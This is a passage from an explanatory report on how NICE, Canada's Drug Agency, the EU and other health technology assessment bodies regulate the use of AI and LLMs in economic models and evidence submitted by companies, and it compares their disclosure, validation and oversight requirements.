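In all of these tests, the researchers already had the answer, which is a weakness. In *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*, Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5 to rebuild a model of the antidepressant venlafaxine. The code ran the first time but gave the wrong results. ChatGPT identified three inputs that the paper had not fully reported, including the drug's cost, and offered to find plausible values by working backwards from the published results. With those values, the results matched.

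Working backwards from published results is a reasonable way to recover a lost model, but matching those results is then weak evidence of accuracy. A company modelling a new medicine has no published result to aim for. It has to decide which health states matter and how long the benefit lasts, and rebuilding somebody else's model hardly tests those decisions. NICE has not tested using generative AI to build a completely new model.

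### The 19 best-practice principles

The HTA Lab combined its review, the three tests and the workshops into 19 advisory principles, which NICE sorts into six groups.

Four of NICE's tests cover purpose and responsibility. Modellers should compare AI with human-led and hybrid approaches, use it where it adds value, remain accountable, and keep human oversight at the critical stages. The amount of oversight should depend on the risk. NICE would start with tasks such as adapting, updating and checking models, and considers AI's value uncertain for building complex ones.

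Under three principles on transparency, modellers should document their work in plain language, make their analyses reproducible and use trustworthy data. Some of the details are useful, such as keeping a log of data sources that the modellers considered and later dropped. Because an LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time, modellers should also control its settings, or repeat the prompt and take the most common answer. NICE suggests that, in the early phase, companies consider submitting a standard model alongside the AI-assisted one. The EAG could then compare the two, but the company would have to build the model twice, and the EAG would have more to review.

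The three technical principles cover validation, data security and compatibility with existing software, mostly Excel. Modellers should decide in advance how to measure accuracy, error rates and human time, a standard that NICE's own tests did not meet.

Another three principles concern ethics, bias and regulation, and three more cover training, cooperation between economists and data scientists, and clear communication. On training, people at the workshops feared that junior economists who never build a model from scratch won't learn to check one. The last three are to keep monitoring and improving the tools, involve stakeholders and follow current guidance.

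### What changed in the position statement

NICE said in October 2025 that it would incorporate the principles into the position statement's section on cost-effectiveness. A copy of the web page from December 2025 instead links to the HTA Lab project and has several changes to the text. NICE left the page's version number and date unchanged, but the reference list includes a source accessed on 24 October 2025, so NICE must have revised the page on or after that date.

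The changes make the statement more optimistic about AI in economic modelling. The 2024 PDF said AI might have a role in "several" of the modelling stages, which the current web text changes to "several or potentially all". The PDF described LLMs writing code after people had designed the model and estimated its inputs, whereas the web text allows for AI assistance with those earlier steps too. It says using generative AI to design models shows early promise, but warns that quality will probably vary with the prompt, the LLM and any task-specific training.

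NICE has also added that early case studies reproduced published results "with close alignment", particularly for simple and well-documented models. It cites two 2024 conference abstracts, both with co-authors from Value Analytics Labs. It does not mention the 53% error in that firm's Alzheimer's test or the deviations of 23% and 37% in Estima's, which readers can find only by following the link. NICE does say that research is at an early stage and that reliability needs testing across more types of model and disease.

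The only change to what NICE asks of organisations is the addition of ELEVATE-GenAI, the ISPOR checklist for LLMs, to the examples of guidance they should follow. In its principles, NICE recommends the checklist for documenting the LLM's characteristics, how others can reproduce the work and how far the results generalise. NICE also cites it on checking outputs for bias by gender, age and ethnicity, and on removing identifying details from patient data. An earlier draft, *The ELEVATE-AI LLMs Framework* (2025), had cited NICE as an example of an HTA body already responding to generative AI.

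Both wordings are online. NICE's separate page on how it developed the statement still has the 2024 paragraphs, and the overview page says the statement was last reviewed in August 2024. NICE's pages show no later numbered version. A company that relies on the statement should therefore record which page it used and when.

NICE plans to finish its broader methods framework by March 2027. NICE's *HTA Lab projects* describes two pilots that are closer to a real appraisal. In one, a company will redo an old submission using AI for tasks such as designing, building and checking the model, but not for the systematic review. In the other, an EAG will review an AI-assisted submission with its usual methods, and NICE will examine how well the EAG detects errors and how much human involvement the work needs. NICE expects the pilots to produce an AI transparency checklist and an update to the 19 principles.

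## How other agencies responded and what critics find missing

Canada's assessment agency adopted NICE's position statement within eight months, keeping much of the wording. The EU issued a short set of principles in 2026, and Germany's institute judges AI tools case by case. Reviewers found no guidance from agencies in several other countries.

### Canada's version of the statement

Canada's Drug Agency (2025), which advises the country's health systems on drugs and other technologies, published its position statement in April 2025. The agency said it had aligned the statement with "all the positions outlined by NICE", apart from minor additions and changes. The statement includes all of NICE's main duties, such as keeping a human in the loop, declaring AI use and using outcome-blind simulations.

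The Canadian agency listed three key changes to NICE's statement: references to Canadian law, some points on ethics and a Canadian definition of AI. That definition comes from a bill before the Canadian Parliament and says AI "enables computers to learn to complete complex tasks" by recognising and replicating patterns in data, whereas NICE's working definition relies on adaptivity and autonomy. But the agency also kept NICE's wording as its definition of "AI methods", the term it uses in most of the duties, so the Canadian statement is no clearer for a company unsure whether its method counts as AI.

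In its new ethics paragraph, the agency calls for AI methods that promote human well-being and safety, foster responsibility, ensure inclusiveness and equity, and promote responsiveness and sustainability. It does not explain how a company would demonstrate any of this. A company can address equity by checking whether its algorithm works worse for some groups of patients, but it is harder to see how an assessor would use "responsiveness".

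One difference missing from the agency's list is that NICE wants organisations to use AI only where there is "demonstrable value", whereas the Canadian agency wants them to use it only "when risks are adequately mitigated". Taken literally, NICE's condition would allow a tool that saves months but leaks patient data, and the Canadian condition would allow a harmless tool that saves no time. In practice the difference is small, because NICE separately asks organisations to address the risks, and the Canadian agency's summary also limits AI to cases where "it adds value".

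The Canadian statement and NICE's now differ on economic models. The Canadian statement still has the wording of NICE's 2024 PDF, without the larger role for AI that NICE later added to its web page. The Canadian agency also refers readers to NICE's statement for checklists, and NICE has since extended the list that Canadian companies will find there.

A worse problem was that the agency told companies to comply with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act once it was available, and expected it to become law in 2025, but the bill containing the act had died three months before the agency published its statement. Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) shows that the bill reached a House of Commons committee in April 2023 and went no further. DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) reported at the time that the bill died when the parliamentary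 session ended on 6 January 2025.

Nothing has replaced the act. The government introduced a new privacy bill in June 2026, but it has no AI-specific part like the old bill's, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the government's national AI strategy favours targeted laws over a standalone AI law. The agency names one other Canadian instrument in the same paragraph, a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI. Companies still have to comply with existing law, including data protection law.

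### Canada's guidance on health records

In July 2026 Canada's Drug Agency went further than NICE on one task, turning unstructured health data into variables that analysts can use. McCool's *Canada's Drug Agency issues guidance on AI-generated real-world evidence for HTA* gives the fullest account. The data include doctors' free-text notes, laboratory information, descriptions of scans and image-based documents. The guidance covers LLMs, other machine learning and rule-based language processing, in which programmers write the rules for finding, say, a diagnosis in a sentence. Rule-based software doesn't learn from data, so it would not meet the definition of AI that the agency took from the bill. Including it is still sensible, because a faulty rule can damage a dataset as much as a faulty model can.

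NICE asked for more explainable methods to be put first but did not make clear whether having a person read the source material counts as one. Canada's Drug Agency has decided that it does for health records. It says that established non-AI approaches, including human abstraction (people reading the records and filling in the variables), should remain the primary approach where they can produce robust results, and that AI may supplement them. Smart & Biggar's *Canada's Drug Agency guidance document on use of AI methods* summarises the rule as AI should not "yet" replace such approaches, which suggests that the agency may relax it.

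Human abstraction could be expensive, and a company with 50,000 patient records cannot realistically have people read them all. But the agency's criterion is whether human abstraction would be robust, not whether it would be affordable. The company might have people read a random sample and present that as the main analysis, with the AI-extracted data as a supplement, though it would be wise to ask the agency first.

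The agency quotes NICE's principle of "augmentation, not replacement" and adds that oversight must be active throughout the work, and that a "cursory sign off" at the end is not enough. This rules out some practices that NICE's wording does not, although McCool gives no figure for how many records a person should check.

The reporting requirements are much more detailed than NICE's. Whatever the method, the company should describe:

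- how it prepared the data before extraction
- the model and its version
- how it extracted the variables and resolved disagreements
- the training and test datasets
- the expertise of the annotators, who label the records used to train or test the model
- the performance measures.

For an LLM, it should also describe the configuration, any fine-tuning (further training for the task), the choice of parameters and the prompting strategy. The annotators' expertise matters because a model's accuracy is measured against their labels. If they misread the notes, a model that makes the same mistakes will score well.

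Companies should also report performance in relevant subgroups and consider how extraction errors could affect the analysis. An overall figure can hide errors that bias a comparison. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients take a new drug and another 1,000 take a different one. The disease gets worse in 400 patients in each group, so the drugs work equally well. If an LLM reading the notes finds 90% of these cases in both groups, it counts 360 in each, and the comparison is still fair. But if the hospitals using the new drug write their notes differently and the LLM finds only 75% of the cases there, it counts 300 against 360, and the new drug appears to prevent one case in six. The overall sensitivity of 82.5% doesn't show this difference between the groups.

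On estimating treatment effects, the agency repeats NICE's view that this is a higher-risk use and asks for most of the same checks.

### The EU's principles for joint clinical assessments

A joint clinical assessment is the EU-level review of a technology's clinical evidence, shared by the member states. Each country judges cost-effectiveness for itself. The company submits a dossier, much as it would to NICE. The HTA Coordination Group, through which the member states oversee these assessments, adopted its first principles on AI in the dossiers on 15 July 2026. The principles are only a few pages long, according to Cytel's *The EU HTA AI Guidance Has Arrived* (2026).

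McCool's *HTA Coordination Group issues guidance on AI use in Joint Clinical Assessment* quotes the principles at length. They come under three headings. Under accountability, the company remains responsible for the whole dossier, including the decision to use AI and the validity of the AI's output. It has to comply with the EU AI Act, copyright law and data protection law, and to bear in mind that the dossier will eventually be public. No step should be "fully automated without a human being ultimately responsible" for its quality and accuracy. Under that wording alone, a company could automate a step completely and name somebody to answer for it, but the group also wants human oversight throughout every step that AI assists.

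The headings of transparency and reporting are where the EU is more specific than NICE.

| | NICE's position statement | EU principles |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as AI | Methods with "some level" of adaptivity and autonomy | All machine learning models, including generative AI |
| Minor uses | No exemption | No need to disclose AI that only improves spelling and grammar |
| Details of the tool | References for the tools used | Name, version, date, developer and intended purpose |
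| Prompts | No request to keep them | Record them and provide them if asked |
| AI output | Declare the use of AI and explain how it worked | Identify the outputs and judgements that AI generated or informed |

Identifying the outputs is probably the most useful of these for an assessor, who would then know which numbers in a table to check first. But "AI-informed" is a broad term, since an LLM that screened the abstracts has in a sense informed every result in the review.

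The exemption for spelling and grammar means companies don't have to declare every use of a word processor, but its limits are also unclear. An LLM asked to tidy a sentence might change "the trial did not show a difference" to "the trial showed that there was no difference". Both are grammatical, but the second makes a much stronger claim.

It is not entirely clear how binding the details are. McCool writes that dossiers "must" identify the tool, while Cytel calls recording the same details a recommendation. Cytel sells services for preparing these dossiers and welcomes the principles as "an enabler rather than a constraint". One of its authors, Dalia Dawoud, was the founding associate director of NICE's HTA Lab.

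NICE wants companies to justify choosing AI over a more common method, and ideally to test machine learning methods with simulations. The EU group mostly leaves such questions to its existing methodological guidance, which still applies, and asks that assessors can still check compliance with it when a company has used AI. A company that submits to both could keep one log of tools, versions, prompts and outputs, but NICE would also expect the company's validation results.

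### Germany, France and the agencies without guidance

*Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) in Health Technology Assessment*, by Poimenidou, Nath and colleagues, is the broadest recent survey. They looked for AI guidance published by nine HTA bodies and judged NICE's the most comprehensive.

In Germany, the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) reportedly permits validated machine learning tools case by case. IQWiG's *Allgemeine Methoden Entwurf für Version 7*, a draft of an earlier edition of its methods paper, already included new text on machine learning. The current edition, *General Methods Version 8.0* (2025), describes the tools that the institute uses for its own products. The case-by-case rule may therefore concern IQWiG's own reviews more than the dossiers that companies submit.

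France's Haute Autorité de Santé (HAS) has run exploratory tests of AI, with promising but preliminary results, but has set no requirements for AI use in submissions. Its *Initial key guiding principles for the use of generative AI in healthcare* (2025) is written for health and social care professionals, not for companies preparing dossiers.

Poimenidou and colleagues found no AI guidance for submissions from five bodies:

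- Ireland's National Centre for Pharmacoeconomics
- the Scottish Medicines Consortium
- TLV, Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency
- Germany's Federal Joint Committee, which decides on the added benefit of new medicines
- Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee.

A second survey, *Current GenAI Policy in HTA* by Bishop, Woolnough and colleagues, covered England, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Only NICE had a formal position statement on generative AI. The other four bodies deferred to the EU's AI Act and its guidelines for joint clinical assessments.

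Deferring to the EU leaves a gap because joint clinical assessments cover only clinical evidence, while countries such as Sweden and Ireland also consider cost-effectiveness. If a company submits an LLM-written economic model to either country, the EU principles do not cover it, and neither survey found national guidance that does.

### The RAISE framework

IQWiG refers to the RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis) framework. Cochrane developed it with Campbell, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which also set standards for systematic reviews.

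RAISE rates uses of AI by task, on a five-level scale of acceptability. According to Poimenidou and colleagues, removing duplicate records is at the acceptable end, while fully automating reviews and using an LLM to synthesise results across studies are at the other. Cochrane formally endorsed RAISE in November 2025, on condition that AI does not compromise the rigour of a review, that people oversee it and that reviewers report its use transparently.

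Unlike NICE's statement, a scale like this gives a company advance notice that some uses are likely to fail. The two documents probably don't conflict on meta-analysis, even though NICE mentions LLMs that write the code for pooling results. An analyst can read and rerun that code, but would have no calculation to check if an LLM read 30 papers and wrote a conclusion.

### What the critics want

Both surveys were abstracts for ISPOR's November 2026 conference in Vienna, and both teams had complaints. All of the critics work for companies that sell research or consulting services to the industry, so they and their clients would benefit from predictable rules. But their descriptions of what is missing are easy to check, and they are largely right about NICE.

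Poimenidou and colleagues, who work for the research company IQVIA, object that no agency has set minimum validation thresholds for particular tasks or standard criteria for accepting AI-assisted work. Companies that submit in several countries therefore have more to document and justify.

A minimum sensitivity threshold would be hard to apply because results from small tests are unreliable. Suppose NICE required 95% sensitivity for screening abstracts, and a company tested its LLM on a sample containing 20 eligible studies. The LLM would pass if it kept at least 19. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass 39% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 97% would fail 12% of the time. A useful rule would also have to set a minimum number of eligible studies for the test, which small reviews might not have. Agencies could more easily require every company to report sensitivity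 with a confidence interval, and leave the judgement to the committee.

Bishop and colleagues, from two consultancies, want mandatory rules that agencies develop with industry. They argue that the lack of such rules is causing "uncertainty, hesitancy, and potentially non-compliance" among manufacturers. This is plausible, but they searched agencies' websites and the literature, and their abstract reports no survey of manufacturers. The claim about non-compliance also makes little sense unless it refers to rules that already apply, namely copyright, data protection and the AI Act.

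The third criticism is a lack of enforcement. In *From Policy to Practice*, Perrault, Khiat and Tunstall reviewed NICE, HAS, Canada's Drug Agency and the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which run the main US public insurance programmes. They found no enforcement mechanisms, staffing requirements or validation standards for AI-assisted work at any of the four. They focused mainly on how agencies govern AI in their own review processes rather than on what companies may submit. The five major publications they identified date from February 2025 to January 2026, so they include neither NICE's original statement nor the Canadian and EU documents of July 2026.

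Penalties would also do little about undeclared use, because an assessor usually cannot detect it. The EU's rule on prompts is more practical because a company that knows an assessor may ask for its prompts has a reason to keep proper records, and if it cannot produce them, it will have to explain why.

### NICE's planned framework

NICE keeps its requirements loose partly because the evidence is still too thin to justify changing its manual, and partly to help industry. In its delivery plan for 2026/27, NICE says it wants to unlock "innovation and efficiencies for industry users" while maintaining clear standards. It describes its approach to evaluating AI-based products as flexible, with evidence requirements in proportion to the stage of the technology. It does not describe its approach to submissions as flexible, but the position statement has a similar effect because almost all of its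 expectations are worded as "should".

AI has progressed so quickly that a list of approved tools or tasks from August 2024 would be badly out of date by now, which supports NICE in not issuing one. RAISE's scale will need regular revision for the same reason. But disclosure rules don't depend on how good the models are. A company can record the version, date and prompts for any LLM, so NICE could make that compulsory without waiting for more evidence.

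NICE's planned best-practice framework is due by March 2027. NICE wants it to cover the use of AI both to produce evidence and to review it. The plan sets no interim milestones, and NICE has promised only annual progress reports. The plan also does not specify whether the framework will include validation thresholds, whether any of it will be compulsory or whether it will replace the position statement.

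The plan does more to answer the criticism about staffing. NICE intends to give all staff access to generative AI tools and core training during 2026/27, and to assess what its guidance teams need. This matters to NICE because it aims to halve the staff time needed for each piece of guidance by 2030. It also wants more HTA bodies abroad to adopt its AI guidance, as Canada did.
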